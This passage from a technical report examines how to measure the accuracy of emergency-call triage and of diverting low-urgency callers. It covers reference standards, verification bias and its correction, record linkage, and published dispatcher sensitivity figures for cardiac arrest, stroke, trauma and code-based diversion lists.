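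Hospital admission is easy to find in the records but is the weakest of these standards. In the Swedish data, about half of the patients were admitted whatever priority the nurse had given them, from 52% at the highest priority to 49% at the lowest. An older patient with a slow infection may well need a hospital bed without needing an ambulance in ten minutes. The nurses' priorities had an AUROC of 0.51 for predicting admission, which is close to guessing, and 0.66 for predicting death within two days.

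### Deaths and time windows

Deaths are hard to misclassify, and death registers include callers whom no ambulance crew saw. *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?* used the Danish register to count deaths one day and 30 days after an emergency call, including deaths among callers who received only phone advice. But counting deaths misses stroke patients who survive with a disability, and it includes people whom no ambulance could have saved.

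A longer window includes more unrelated deaths. Someone might call about a sprained wrist and die of cancer three weeks later. A short window excludes most of these coincidences, but it also misses patients who get worse slowly. In Yorkshire, only about a third of the deaths and cases of organ support within 30 days occurred in the first 72 hours. A sensible window for a cardiac arrest is therefore much too short for an infection. Diverted callers may also need a longer window, because someone who follows a web link to a clinic can take a day or more to reach a hospital. Once a centre has the records, it can easily report counts for two windows, such as three days and 30 days.

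Registers can limit how precisely a study defines its time window for counting deaths. The Danish register records the date of death but not the time, so a study that counted only same-day deaths would miss someone who called at 11 pm and died at 1 am. *A classification system for identifying patients dead on ambulance arrival* also included deaths on the following date to capture all deaths within 24 hours. Its window therefore ran for up to 48 hours, depending on when the patient called.

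### Does the harm have to be avoidable?

Expert reviewers can listen to the recording, read the medical records and judge whether a different decision would have helped. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014) describes such a review in Denmark. Dispatchers had given 94,488 callers a priority below lights and siren. Of these callers, 192 died on the date of the call, and 152 of those who died had enough records to review. Three outside anaesthesiologists with long experience of ambulance work discussed every case over two days and settled disagreements by majority vote.

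They judged none of the 152 deaths definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable. One of the 18 was a 77-year-old woman whose son had found her on the floor. He told the dispatcher that she might have a broken arm and twice mentioned that she was having severe trouble breathing. The dispatcher sent an ambulance for a possible fracture, and the crew found her in cardiac arrest.

A review like this can pick up errors that hospital codes would not reveal, but it is slow, and because the reviewers knew that every patient had died, a warning in a recording may have seemed clearer to them than it was. The results also depend on how reviewers define a potentially avoidable death. Andersen and colleagues cite a Finnish review in which reviewers judged 32.9% of deaths among lower-priority patients potentially avoidable, compared with 11.8% in Denmark, but they could not tell whether the Finnish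 reviewers had used the same criteria.

A call can also be an emergency even if the patient's death was not preventable. A 91-year-old woman in the Danish study got a lower-priority ambulance for stomach pain. She had a ruptured aortic aneurysm, declined further treatment and died seven hours after the call. The panel reasonably classed her death as non-preventable, but a ruptured aneurysm is an emergency, so her call was under-triaged.

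A missed emergency is not always the dispatcher's fault. In five of the 18 potentially preventable deaths, the panel thought that the dispatcher had responded adequately to what the caller said. A centre should include these cases in its miss rate, because the patients needed a faster response whether or not anyone could have known it, but should leave them out when deciding whom to discipline or retrain. Counting only preventable deaths would make almost any system look safe, and the result would depend on the speed of local ambulances as well as on the triage.

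### Training and testing on the same outcome

Spangler and colleagues trained their model on Swedish records from 2016 and 2017 to predict hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. They compared it with the dispatch nurses using patients from 2018, and the model did better on all three outcomes. If it had set the priorities, the share of lowest-priority patients who needed critical care would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%.

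This comparison favours the model, because its developers had optimised it for the outcomes in the test, while the nurses also considered what patients would need before reaching hospital. The model did worse than the nurses on these prehospital needs. Under its priorities, the share of lowest-priority patients who needed treatment from the ambulance crew would have risen from 60.5% to 75.0%, and the share taken to hospital with lights and siren would have risen from 1.7% to 6.1%.

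The model's lead was at least partly real, however. Under the model, the lowest-priority patients would also have had a lower average early warning score (1.55 instead of 2.33), which the model was not trained to predict. A fair test needs an outcome that the model was not trained on, which is why Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) chose the early warning score as the main outcome of a later trial in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*.

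### Police and fire calls

Researchers have studied police and fire calls much less, so a centre would probably have to write its own standard. For fire calls, the crew's incident report is the closest thing to a severity rating. The centre could count a call as an emergency if the crew found a spreading fire or someone trapped, or asked for reinforcements. For police calls, it could use what officers found at the scene, such as an injured person, a weapon or a suspect who was still there.

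Police calls raise some of the same problems as medical calls. Officers who arrive in time to scare off a burglar may find only a shaken householder, so a fast response that worked looks like over-triage. Officers who arrive three hours late and find an empty street learn very little about whether there was a fight. Ambulance and hospital records of an assault at the same address would be better evidence. If the centre diverted the caller to an online form, a reviewer could also read the submitted report and judge whether the crime was still going on when they called.

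Records from different services often fail to match. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm*, a study of car crashes in Western Australia, found a crash record for only 66.7% of the ambulance records. Some people who need an ambulance after a crash never report the crash or involve the police.

### Callers whom nobody examines

Most of these standards require a crew or a hospital to see the patient, which diversion is meant to avoid. Waalwijk and colleagues included only patients whom an ambulance took to hospital. Spangler and colleagues did the same in the main analysis of their 2019 study, and *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* left out every call that did not lead to an ambulance. Their results are useful for choosing between a faster and a slower ambulance, but not for counting emergencies among callers who got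 no ambulance.

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 calls, sends crews to 6,000 and diverts the other 4,000. The crews find 600 emergencies. Nobody follows up the diverted callers, but the centre learns of 10 emergencies among them, perhaps through a complaint or a second call. Its sensitivity seems to be 600 out of 610, or 98.4%.

The centre's sensitivity estimate is subject to verification bias, which arises when researchers know the outcomes of callers who got a response but not of those who were diverted. The 10 known emergencies among the diverted calls are a minimum. If the centre had heard about just two of them, its measured sensitivity would have been even higher, at 99.7%. A centre that learns less about the callers it diverts can therefore appear safer.

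The problem, called verification bias, is common in medicine, where doctors rarely order an invasive test for someone whose first test was normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

A related bias arises when researchers check every patient but use different methods for different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. An emergency centre would do something similar if it judged callers who got an ambulance by the crew's rating, and those who did not by whether they were admitted to hospital. A diverted patient with a serious but brief emergency would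 then be much less likely to be counted as an emergency.

### Checking a random sample

The best remedy is to choose some diverted callers at random and find out what happened to each. Suppose the centre checks 400 of the 4,000 and finds that 4 of them, or 1%, had an emergency. This suggests 40 missed emergencies among all 4,000. Sensitivity is then 600 out of 640, or 93.8%, and the miss rate is 6.2% instead of the apparent 1.6%.

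This calculation is a simple case of the Begg-Greenes correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it. It applies the share of emergencies among the checked callers to everyone in the same group:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{N_s\,e_s}{N_s\,e_s+N_d\,e_d}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of calls that were sent a response, $N_d$ is the number that were diverted, and $e_s$ and $e_d$ are the shares of checked calls in each group that were emergencies. In the example, the numerator is 6,000 × 10% = 600, and the denominator is that 600 plus 4,000 × 1% = 40.

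The correction can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of a cancer scan on 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% (50 out of 55). Applying the biopsy results to everyone scanned gives about 67 cancers among the people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 out of 117).

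Cronin and Vickers focus mainly on how fragile the corrected figure is. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was about as imprecise as in a study of 100 people who had all had the test.

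The emergency centre has the same difficulty, because its estimate of 40 missed emergencies is based on only four found among the 400 callers it checked. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, which means 11 to 102 missed emergencies among the 4,000 diverted callers and a sensitivity between about 85% and 98%. If the centre checked 1,600 callers and found 16 emergencies, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to roughly 90% to 96%. Even if it found no emergencies among 400 callers, there could plausibly be up to about 37 among the 4,000.

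A centre can get more out of the same 400 checks by checking a larger share of the riskier calls. Suppose the AI gave 800 of the diverted calls a score close to the threshold. The centre checks 200 of these and finds 6 emergencies, then checks 200 of the other 3,200 and finds 1. Each checked call near the threshold represents 4 calls, and each of the others represents 16, so the estimate is 6 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 40 missed emergencies. Without these weights, 7 emergencies in 400 checks would suggest 70 among all 4,000 diverted calls, which is too high because the centre checked more heavily where emergencies were more likely. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on the one emergency found among the lower-risk calls, which adds 16 to the total.

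Weighting works only if the centre knows each caller's chance of being checked, so it fails when callers select themselves. Mason, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, report that about 10% of the callers whom England's NHS 111 line advised to look after themselves or see a family doctor went to an emergency department instead. About 88% of those visits were urgent. The callers who went were probably those who felt worst, so this figure can't be applied to everyone who was given that advice. The same problem affects cases found with trigger tools, which flag events such as a hospital admission soon after diversion.

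*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some people never had the definitive test. Some methods allow for a person's chance of being tested to depend on the unknown outcome. But they require an assumption about how strong that link is, and the data alone usually can't show whether the assumption is right.

### Linking records

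A centre can look for diverted callers in hospital and death records instead of contacting them. This search can cover all 4,000 at once, but only if the call record identifies them.

Mason and colleagues linked nearly 30 million records of emergency care in Yorkshire and the Humber. They could match 69.1% of the ambulance records in which a crew took the patient to hospital, but only 23.9% of the others, and calls handled entirely by phone were especially hard to match. One reason is that only 14.4% of ambulance records contained a valid NHS number, the patient's national health identifier, compared with 96.3% of NHS 111 calls. For patients without a number, they compared names, ages and postcodes with those of people who had arrived at the same hospital at about the same time. That method can't work for a diverted caller, who has no known hospital or arrival time.

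A caller may have no matching hospital record because they never went to hospital, or because they went and the match failed. A centre that always assumes they never went will undercount its misses. If 40 diverted callers had emergencies and the centre could link only a quarter of them to hospital records, it would find 10 and report a sensitivity of 98.4%, the same misleading figure it got without any follow-up.

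*Supporting the ambulance service to safely convey fewer patients to hospital*, the protocol for a study of seizure patients, gives a more optimistic estimate of linkage, at least 85% of patients in a newer Yorkshire database that includes deaths. It also cites evidence that patients with and without a match are broadly similar. This is encouraging for tracing patients who saw a crew, but callers who spoke only to a voice agent may be harder to identify.

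### Callers who cannot be traced

Even a random sample will include people who don't answer the phone and don't appear in any record. The centre shouldn't drop them, since a caller may not be answering because she is in intensive care. It can calculate a best case, in which none of them had an emergency, and a worst case, in which all of them did. The table shows both cases for the sample of 400, assuming the centre found four emergencies among the callers it could trace.

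| Untraced callers in the sample | Missed emergencies among all 4,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 40 to 140 | 81.1% to 93.8% |
| 100 | 40 to 1,040 | 36.6% to 93.8% |

These ranges leave out sampling uncertainty, which would widen them further. With 100 untraced callers, the worst case is hardly informative because it assumes, implausibly, that all 100 had an emergency. With 10, the range is narrow enough to be useful. Pursuing 400 callers through phone calls, family doctors, hospitals and the death register is therefore usually better than trying once to reach all 4,000.

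The same calculation applies to the Danish review, which excluded 40 of the 192 deaths because too little information survived. Andersen and colleagues had no reason to think these deaths were more preventable than the others. But the potentially preventable share could have been anything from 9% (18 of 192), if none of the 40 were preventable, to 30% (58 of 192), if all of them were. They also had to leave out more than a third of all calls from the start because dispatchers had not recorded a valid identity number and a protocol code. A centre that diverts calls can avoid much of this data loss by asking for a name, date of birth and working phone number before the call ends.

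## How well dispatch protocols recognise time-critical conditions

To judge an AI tool against human dispatchers, a centre needs to know how often the dispatchers miss emergencies. Bohm and Kurland reviewed the evidence up to May 2017 and found 18 studies: five each on cardiac arrest, stroke and overall priority, two on major trauma and one on heart attacks. They graded the evidence as very low to low, mainly because nearly all the studies were retrospective. They could not pool the results because the studies used different protocols, reference standards and definitions of specificity.

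Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added a large Canadian sample, better evidence on trauma and some lower figures for stroke. Most also rely on old records.

### Cardiac arrest

In the studies that Bohm and Kurland reviewed, the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised ranged from 65.9% in Canada to 93.0% in Japan. Britain (75.9%), Copenhagen (80.7%) and the Skåne region of southern Sweden (86.0%) were in between. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests, which is lower than the 34.1% missed in the Canadian result.

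To recognise a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to establish that the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally. Breathing is harder to judge because patients can gasp after an arrest. The Japanese centre reached a sensitivity of 93.0% after it adopted a protocol with keywords for abnormal breathing, but specificity was only 50%, so dispatchers also suspected an arrest in half of the comparison patients who did not have one.

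Measured sensitivity also depends on how researchers check for recognition. In the study of Copenhagen and Skåne, sensitivity was higher when the researchers listened to the calls, presumably because the recorded code does not always reflect what the dispatcher understood.

A dispatcher can miss a cardiac arrest without under-triaging the call. In a Finnish study by Salminen and colleagues, all 99 calls recorded as "unconscious" got an ambulance with lights and siren, because the dispatch system had no lower priority for them. If the dispatcher did not realise that one of those patients was in cardiac arrest, the ambulance still came quickly, but the caller may not have received instructions for chest compressions.

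### Stroke

Dispatchers generally do worse on stroke. The table combines results from Bohm and Kurland's review with others that Almutairi, Wirawan and colleagues (2025) report in *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*.

| Place | Strokes that dispatchers recognised | Suspected strokes that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Australia | 28% | not given |
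| United Kingdom | 51.5% | 12.8% |
| Berlin | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Copenhagen | 66% | 30% |
| Vaud, Switzerland | 67.8% | 9.4% |
| Helsinki | 72.0% | not given |
| Salt Lake City | 86.4% | 20.0% |

*Emergency Medical Services dispatcher recognition of stroke*, a systematic review with a different selection of studies, found an even wider range, from 17.9% to 83.0% across 22 papers. The Salt Lake City result is less impressive than it looks because the specificity was 26.6%, meaning that the protocol's stroke questions gave a positive result for about three quarters of the patients who had not had a stroke.

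Bohm and Kurland also give a sensitivity of 77.7% for a study in Mashhad, Iran, but that figure is the share of all patients whom dispatchers triaged correctly, which Almutairi and colleagues report as accuracy. Dispatchers over-triaged 11.6% of patients and under-triaged the remaining 10.7%.

Strokes are difficult to recognise by phone because the dispatcher can't see a drooping face or test a weak arm. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* adds that the symptoms may be vague and that other conditions can resemble a stroke. The caller is often a relative describing the patient's symptoms. In Helsinki, bad phone lines, language barriers, unclear speech, and falls or collapses all contributed to missed strokes.

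Dispatchers often don't think of stroke. Rischel, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *LiVE-STROKE*, studied 550 Copenhagen calls in which the dispatcher had asked for live video from the caller's phone. Dispatchers had considered stroke before the video started in 84% of the strokes they later recognised, but in only 28% of those they missed, leaving out brief strokes whose symptoms clear up within a day. Video can't help much unless dispatchers use it to look for signs of stroke, and they properly checked both the face and the limbs in only 16% of the calls.

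These calls also show that dispatchers can send an urgent ambulance without recognising a stroke. Hospitals diagnosed a stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA) in 136 of the patients. Dispatchers had recognised 73 of them (54%) but sent an ambulance with lights and siren to 97 (71%). Some of the other 39 had TIAs, for which Danish guidelines allow a slower ambulance. The percentages don't apply to Copenhagen's stroke calls in general, since dispatchers seem to have used video mostly when they were unsure. But a study that measures only whether dispatchers recognised the stroke will overstate how many stroke patients wait too long.

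For ordinary calls, Rischel and colleagues cite an earlier Copenhagen study in which dispatchers recognised 64% of strokes on the emergency line and 25% on the out-of-hours line, which is for non-emergencies. Nurses and paramedics trained in emergency calls work on both lines. Strokes on the out-of-hours line were probably harder to spot, because the callers had not thought they needed an ambulance. The 25% is the most relevant human figure for an AI agent on a non-emergency line, but a vendor who looked up how well dispatchers recognise stroke would find a much higher one.

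Attempts to improve recognition have had mixed results. In Victoria, adding the MPDS's stroke questions made no difference (28.5% before and 28.2% after). Almutairi and colleagues report that an online course for British dispatchers raised sensitivity from 63% to 80%. A machine-learning model tested on recorded Copenhagen calls reached 63.0%, compared with 52.7% for the dispatchers. This improvement was smaller than the one from the British course, so software may not be the only way for a centre to raise its baseline.

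### Heart attacks, major trauma and sepsis

The review's only study of heart attacks followed 2,285 people in western Sweden who dialled 112 with chest pain. Dispatchers identified 82.6% of those with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly drops. The study did not include people whose heart attacks caused breathlessness or nausea without chest pain, and those patients are probably easier to miss.

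A centre can identify nearly all urgent patients with chest pain by treating chest pain itself as urgent. In the Finnish study, dispatchers gave an urgent priority to 105 of the 110 chest pain patients whom crews judged urgent, but also to 411 whom crews did not judge urgent.

Both of the review's trauma studies concerned the decision to send a helicopter. In a Dutch study, the criteria identified 87.7% of patients with major trauma. In London, paramedics identified 80.2% by questioning callers and considering how the injury had happened. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary ambulance dispatch, because a patient who doesn't get a helicopter may still get a fast ambulance.

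The Dutch cohort that Waalwijk and colleagues studied is a better guide for ordinary ambulances. Dispatchers gave the highest priority to 83.8% of the patients who needed specialised care, while crews who had examined the same patients gave it to only 74.5% of them on the drive to hospital. The two decisions differ slightly, because a patient may be stable by the time of the drive, but the gap is a reason not to treat the crews' use of lights and siren as the true measure of urgency.

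*EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same sensitivity. Dispatchers in Oslo gave high priority to 872 of 1,028 severely injured patients (85%). About half of the 156 they missed had fallen from a low height, for example by tripping at home. After adjusting for age, type of accident and other factors, patients who were fully or almost fully conscious had more than five times the odds of getting a low priority. When a caller says that someone has tripped and is talking normally, the injury does not seem serious, even if the person is bleeding inside the skull.

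None of the 18 studies in Bohm and Kurland's review covers sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Callers may well describe sepsis as weakness or confusion, so the results for vague complaints, later in this section, are probably a better guide to how well protocols recognise it than the results for chest pain or trauma.

### Studies that start from confirmed patients

Much of this research starts with patients who had the condition and works back to their calls. *Medical dispatchers recognise substantial amount of acute stroke during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2016), for instance, started with 2,653 Copenhagen patients who had a final diagnosis of stroke or transient ischaemic attack. This is an efficient way to measure sensitivity, because researchers don't have to establish what was wrong with everyone else who called.

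But such a study can't give a false omission rate, because its list of patients doesn't include the other calls in which dispatchers did not suspect a stroke. With a sensitivity of 66.2%, the dispatchers missed about 900 of the patients. The false omission rate would be about 4% if there were 20,000 of those other calls, and about 0.4% if there were 200,000.

Treating a selected sample as though it represented all calls can give very misleading results. Nilsbakken and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 53%, which implies that 47% of low-priority patients were severely injured. Their data came from a trauma registry, which mainly records patients who were badly hurt or for whom a hospital had called its trauma team, and they excluded moderate injuries when calculating the rate. In the Dutch cohort, which included minor injuries, only about 500 of the 62,221 lower-priority patients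 (0.8%) were severely injured on a similar scale, although dispatchers in the two countries had almost the same sensitivity.

Bohm and Kurland write that all ten of their cardiac arrest and stroke studies measured accuracy among confirmed patients, but judging by the published figures, at least two appear to have covered all calls. One is the British cardiac arrest study, which had 469,400 calls. The review also lists 8,830, which is probably the number of calls that dispatchers treated as arrests. If 26.8% of these were real, as the review states, dispatchers recognised about 2,370 arrests. At a sensitivity of 75.9%, they must have missed about 750 more. Those 750 are 0.16% of the remaining 460,570 calls, which matches the study's negative predictive value of 99.8%.

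The same calculation works for the stroke study in Vaud. Dispatchers suspected a recent stroke in 427 of 27,719 calls and were right in about 40 of them. They missed about 19 of 59 strokes, or 32%, but their false omission rate was 0.07%. A tiny false omission rate is almost guaranteed for a single condition because very few callers have it.

### Studies of whole groups of dispatches

Ball, Williams and colleagues (2016) ran the largest of the studies on overall priority, *Association between ambulance dispatch priority and patient condition*, which analysed all 211,473 emergency ambulance dispatches in Perth over 18 months. They counted a patient as time-critical if the crew drove to hospital at the highest priority, or if the patient died after the crew attempted resuscitation. Dispatchers gave the highest priority to 6,520 of the 6,987 time-critical cases, a sensitivity of 93.3%.

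This study's abstract reports 467 time-critical cases among 99,988 lower-priority dispatches, so the false omission rate is 0.47% and the negative predictive value is 99.53%. Bohm and Kurland mistakenly report 0.47% as the negative predictive value, which would mean that nearly every lower-priority patient had a time-critical condition.

The table compares the Perth study with three others, using their published counts. The third column also gives the sensitivity a centre would get by assigning the same number of high priorities at random.

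| Study | Urgent on crew's assessment | Dispatches given high priority | Sensitivity | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth | 3.3% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 0.5% |
| Tampere, Finland | 12.7% | 36.5% | 84.5% | 3.1% |
| Quebec City region | 20.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 5.4% |
| Sweden, dispatcher alone | 44.8% | 42.5% | 54.6% | 35.4% |
| Sweden, with nurse support | 33.2% | 19.9% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

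The Swedish and Perth studies defined an emergency differently, so the Swedish dispatchers' far worse results are not directly comparable with Perth's. Nearly half of the Swedish patients counted as urgent, because the study included everyone in the top two of the crews' four categories. For patients in the top category alone, dispatchers working without a nurse had a sensitivity of 66%. An AI tool with a sensitivity of 80% would score higher than the Swedish dispatchers and lower than those in Perth, but neither comparison would mean much unless the tool had been tested on the same calls, using the same definition of an emergency.

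The Swedish study, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, does not show that nurses made triage worse. Dispatchers asked a nurse for help in only about 5% of calls. They had no set rules for when to ask and probably did so when a case was unclear. Calls with a nurse also got the highest priority less than half as often as calls without one, which lowers sensitivity even if the nurse's judgement is just as good. Specificity was 84.8% with a nurse and 67.3% without.

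A protocol's measured sensitivity depends on which priorities count as urgent. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) compared dispatchers' priorities with crews' decisions about the drive to hospital in 96,099 cases in Quebec. The region uses the MPDS questions and codes but sets its own priorities. The researchers counted the top three of five levels as urgent, including a large middle level at which crews decide whether to use lights and siren. Counting that level as non-urgent would lower sensitivity from 94.4% to 68.0%.

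The organisation that maintains the MPDS objected to this grouping for a different reason. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error regarding 'overtriage'* that it exaggerates over-triage. A 50-year-old with chest pain needs a crew to check the heart promptly, they write, and the dispatcher was right to send one even if the patient turns out to be stable. This is a fair defence of sending an ambulance to someone at risk, but the grouping also makes under-triage look rarer, because a patient who needed lights and siren but got a slower, middle-level ambulance counts as a success.

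Nicoletta and colleagues also calculated that the standard MPDS priorities would have had a sensitivity of 90.0%. They report under-triage of 7.2% for that system, but this is the false omission rate. Their methods section defines under-triage as the miss rate, which would be 10%.

Sources disagree on the sensitivity found in a small Swedish study in the rural county of Jämtland. Bohm and Kurland give it as 95.9% in their text and 93.32% in their table. The second number is identical to Perth's, so it is probably a copying error, especially as their text also gives Perth's specificity for Jämtland. Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, give 94.5% for the same study. They explain that the figure is so high because the Jämtland researchers combined the top two of the three dispatch priorities, so a dispatcher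 could miss an urgent patient only by choosing the lowest.

### The Stockholm simulation

Torlén and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown outcomes by using simulated patients. They wrote 26 scenarios based on recorded calls, and eight experts agreed on the right priority for each. Trained actors then phoned 53 dispatchers, who handled half of the calls with Sweden's existing protocol and half with a prototype. The analysis covered 1,293 calls.

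With the existing protocol, dispatchers gave top priority to 82.6% of the cases that needed it, compared with 54.0% for the prototype. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the prototype had four priority levels and the existing protocol had three. A top-level case assigned to the prototype's second level counted as a miss, even though both levels were for serious cases. Merging those two levels raised the prototype's sensitivity to 78.9%.

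The dispatchers had also trained on the existing protocol and used it at work, but had only some reading material and a 30-minute session to learn the prototype. The existing protocol may still be better, but the simulation can't separate its quality from the dispatchers' experience with it. A centre that compares a new AI tool with a familiar protocol could have the same problem.

In a simulation, researchers know the right answer for every call, including calls that need no ambulance. But they also choose the mix of cases, so the predictive values don't apply to a real dispatch centre. The paper's negative predictive values are unusable anyway, because most of them are just 100 minus the positive predictive value.

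### Why a good overall figure can hide a poor one

Overall sensitivity is an average, in which each type of call counts in proportion to the number of emergencies it contains:

$$\text{overall sensitivity}=\sum_i w_i\,s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all emergencies in type $i$, and $s_i$ is the sensitivity for that type. A centre's low sensitivity for a type with few emergencies has little effect on its overall sensitivity. The Quebec counts are an example.

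| Recorded complaint | Urgent patients | Missed | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick person | 1,375 | 429 | 31% | 5.5% |
| Fall | 1,357 | 254 | 19% | 6.7% |
| Abdominal pain | 343 | 123 | 36% | 6.6% |
| All others | 16,412 | 276 | 2% | 4.1% |
| Total | 19,487 | 1,082 | 6% | 5.4% |

The first three complaints account for 16% of the urgent patients but 74% of the misses. Sensitivity for the rest is high largely because the region treats every call about chest pain, breathing difficulty, stroke, seizures or unconsciousness as urgent. This rule guarantees 100% sensitivity for those five complaints, whatever else the caller says.

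The false omission rate barely reflects the problem. For "sick person", it is almost the same as the overall rate, although dispatchers missed nearly a third of the urgent patients. The Finnish study has an even clearer example in "general weakness", where dispatchers gave a non-urgent priority to 18 of the 44 urgent patients, a miss rate of 41%. But the false omission rate for that complaint was 2.1%, lower than the study's overall rate of 3.1%.

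These results group patients by the complaint the dispatcher recorded, not by their medical condition. In Finland, dispatchers gave an urgent priority to 65 of the 67 urgent patients whose calls they had recorded as strokes. That 97% does not contradict the Copenhagen figure of 66%, because a Finnish stroke patient whose call was recorded as a fall would appear under falls. To count the strokes it misses, a centre has to start from hospital diagnoses and look for those patients under every complaint.

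The complaints under which protocols miss urgent patients also vary from place to place. In Perth, Ball and colleagues found more time-critical patients than expected among the lower-priority calls for seizures and breathing problems. In Quebec, the protocol missed no urgent patients under those complaints because it had no non-urgent priority for either one.

### The baseline for a tool that handles low-urgency calls

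An AI tool that sorts only low-urgency calls has to find the emergencies that a dispatcher or the caller has already missed, such as a serious infection that sounds like tiredness.

Suppose a centre in the Quebec region gave such a tool all 20,210 calls that dispatchers had rated as non-urgent, including the 1,082 emergencies they had missed. If the tool recognised 80% of those emergencies and diverted the other 216, its supplier could correctly say that 98.9% of the region's 19,487 emergencies still got an ambulance. But dispatchers had already recognised most of them, and the tool's own miss rate would be 20%. On the same basis, the supplier of a tool that diverted every call it received could claim 94.4%. A tool's sensitivity should therefore be calculated only from the emergencies among the calls it handled.

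The human figure needs the same restriction. Three of the studies show what crews found when they visited patients at the lowest priority.

| Study | Share of dispatches at lowest priority | Urgent patients found there | Share of those dispatches | Share of all urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere, Finland | 28% | 27 of 1,815 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Quebec City region | 12% | 526 of 11,331 | 4.6% | 2.7% |
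| Sweden, dispatcher alone | 5% | 305 of 1,203 | 25.4% | 3.0% |

In each study, about 3% of the urgent patients had been given the lowest priority. But the Finnish dispatchers gave that priority to more than a quarter of all dispatches, so diverting those calls would free far more ambulances than in Sweden while missing roughly the same share of emergencies. The Swedish lowest-priority group would be a poor candidate for diversion because a quarter of its 1,203 patients were urgent on the study's broad definition, and crews placed 58 in their most serious category.

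All of these patients got an ambulance, even if it came late, and the crew could correct the dispatcher's mistake. Diversion would remove both that check and the easiest source of data on how often dispatchers are wrong about low-urgency calls, so a centre should collect baseline data while crews still visit these patients.

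## What happened to callers diverted to nurses

Ambulance services were diverting callers to nurses long before they had AI, and have done so in Melbourne since 2003. An AI diverter usually takes over either picking out the callers who can safely leave the ambulance queue or assessing those callers by phone.

### Choosing codes that are safe to divert

Most centres start from the protocol code, looking up what crews found when they visited past patients with each code, then picking the codes with few seriously ill patients. *One EMS System Develops a Rational 911 Response* (JEMS, 2019) describes how Alameda County, California, linked each 911 call's code to the crew's record to count critical treatments and deaths under every code. Melbourne's ambulance service chose types of case in which paramedics had rarely treated or transported the patient and the patient rarely called again within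 24 hours, as Eastwood, Morgans and colleagues (2018) explain in *Patient and case characteristics associated with 'no paramedic treatment' for low-acuity cases*.

A code with a low treatment rate can still be unsafe to divert. In the same study, phone staff assessed 436 patients for neurological symptoms or a brief stroke and then sent them ambulances. Crews gave 58.3% of these patients no advanced treatment. A stroke patient may need nothing from the crew except a fast drive to hospital, so a centre that chose which codes to divert by treatment rate alone could divert stroke patients.

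Heartland Fire & Rescue, a fire service in San Diego County, California, lists 92 codes for calls that can be diverted to nurses. Its presentation, *Nurse Navigator*, shows that these include minor cases under alarming headings such as chest pain, choking and gunshot wounds. Whatever the code, the service does not divert children, suicidal callers, people impaired by drink or drugs, or patients who are not calling for themselves.

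To support the list, Heartland Fire & Rescue compared it with a 2021 study by Vithalani, Scott and Olola of 119,751 calls in the Dallas area, which used crews' records to identify patients with a time-sensitive critical illness. The study had results for 82 of Heartland's 92 codes, covering 11,251 cases. Of those patients, 7 (0.062%) had such an illness, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.025% to 0.13%.

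This is reassuring about the list as a whole but is weak evidence about any single code. The 82 codes averaged 137 cases each. A code with 137 cases and no critically ill patients could still have a true critical-illness rate of about 2%, and if all seven patients had shared one such code, its rate would have been 5%. The other ten codes have no data. Crews' records may also miss an illness that only a hospital test would reveal.

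The 0.062% is a false omission rate for a rule that diverts every call with a listed code. To calculate the rule's miss rate, Heartland would also need the number of critically ill patients among all 119,751 calls.

### Applying the list to new calls

A centre that picks codes because they look safe in its own records will usually find them less safe later. Suppose 100 codes have 137 past cases each, and the true rate of critical illness is 1% under every one of them. By luck, about 25 of the codes will have no critically ill patients on record, yet 1% of the next callers given those codes would be critically ill. A centre can avoid this error by choosing the codes using one set of calls and checking them on another. The Dallas calls are a fair test of Heartland's list only if nobody used them to draw it up.

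Software can also change which patients get a given code. In the past calls, human dispatchers chose a more urgent code when they heard something alarming, which kept most critically ill patients off the list. If software asks the questions and misses some of those cues, the same codes will include sicker patients. Another 14 critically ill patients among the 11,251 Dallas cases would have tripled the rate.

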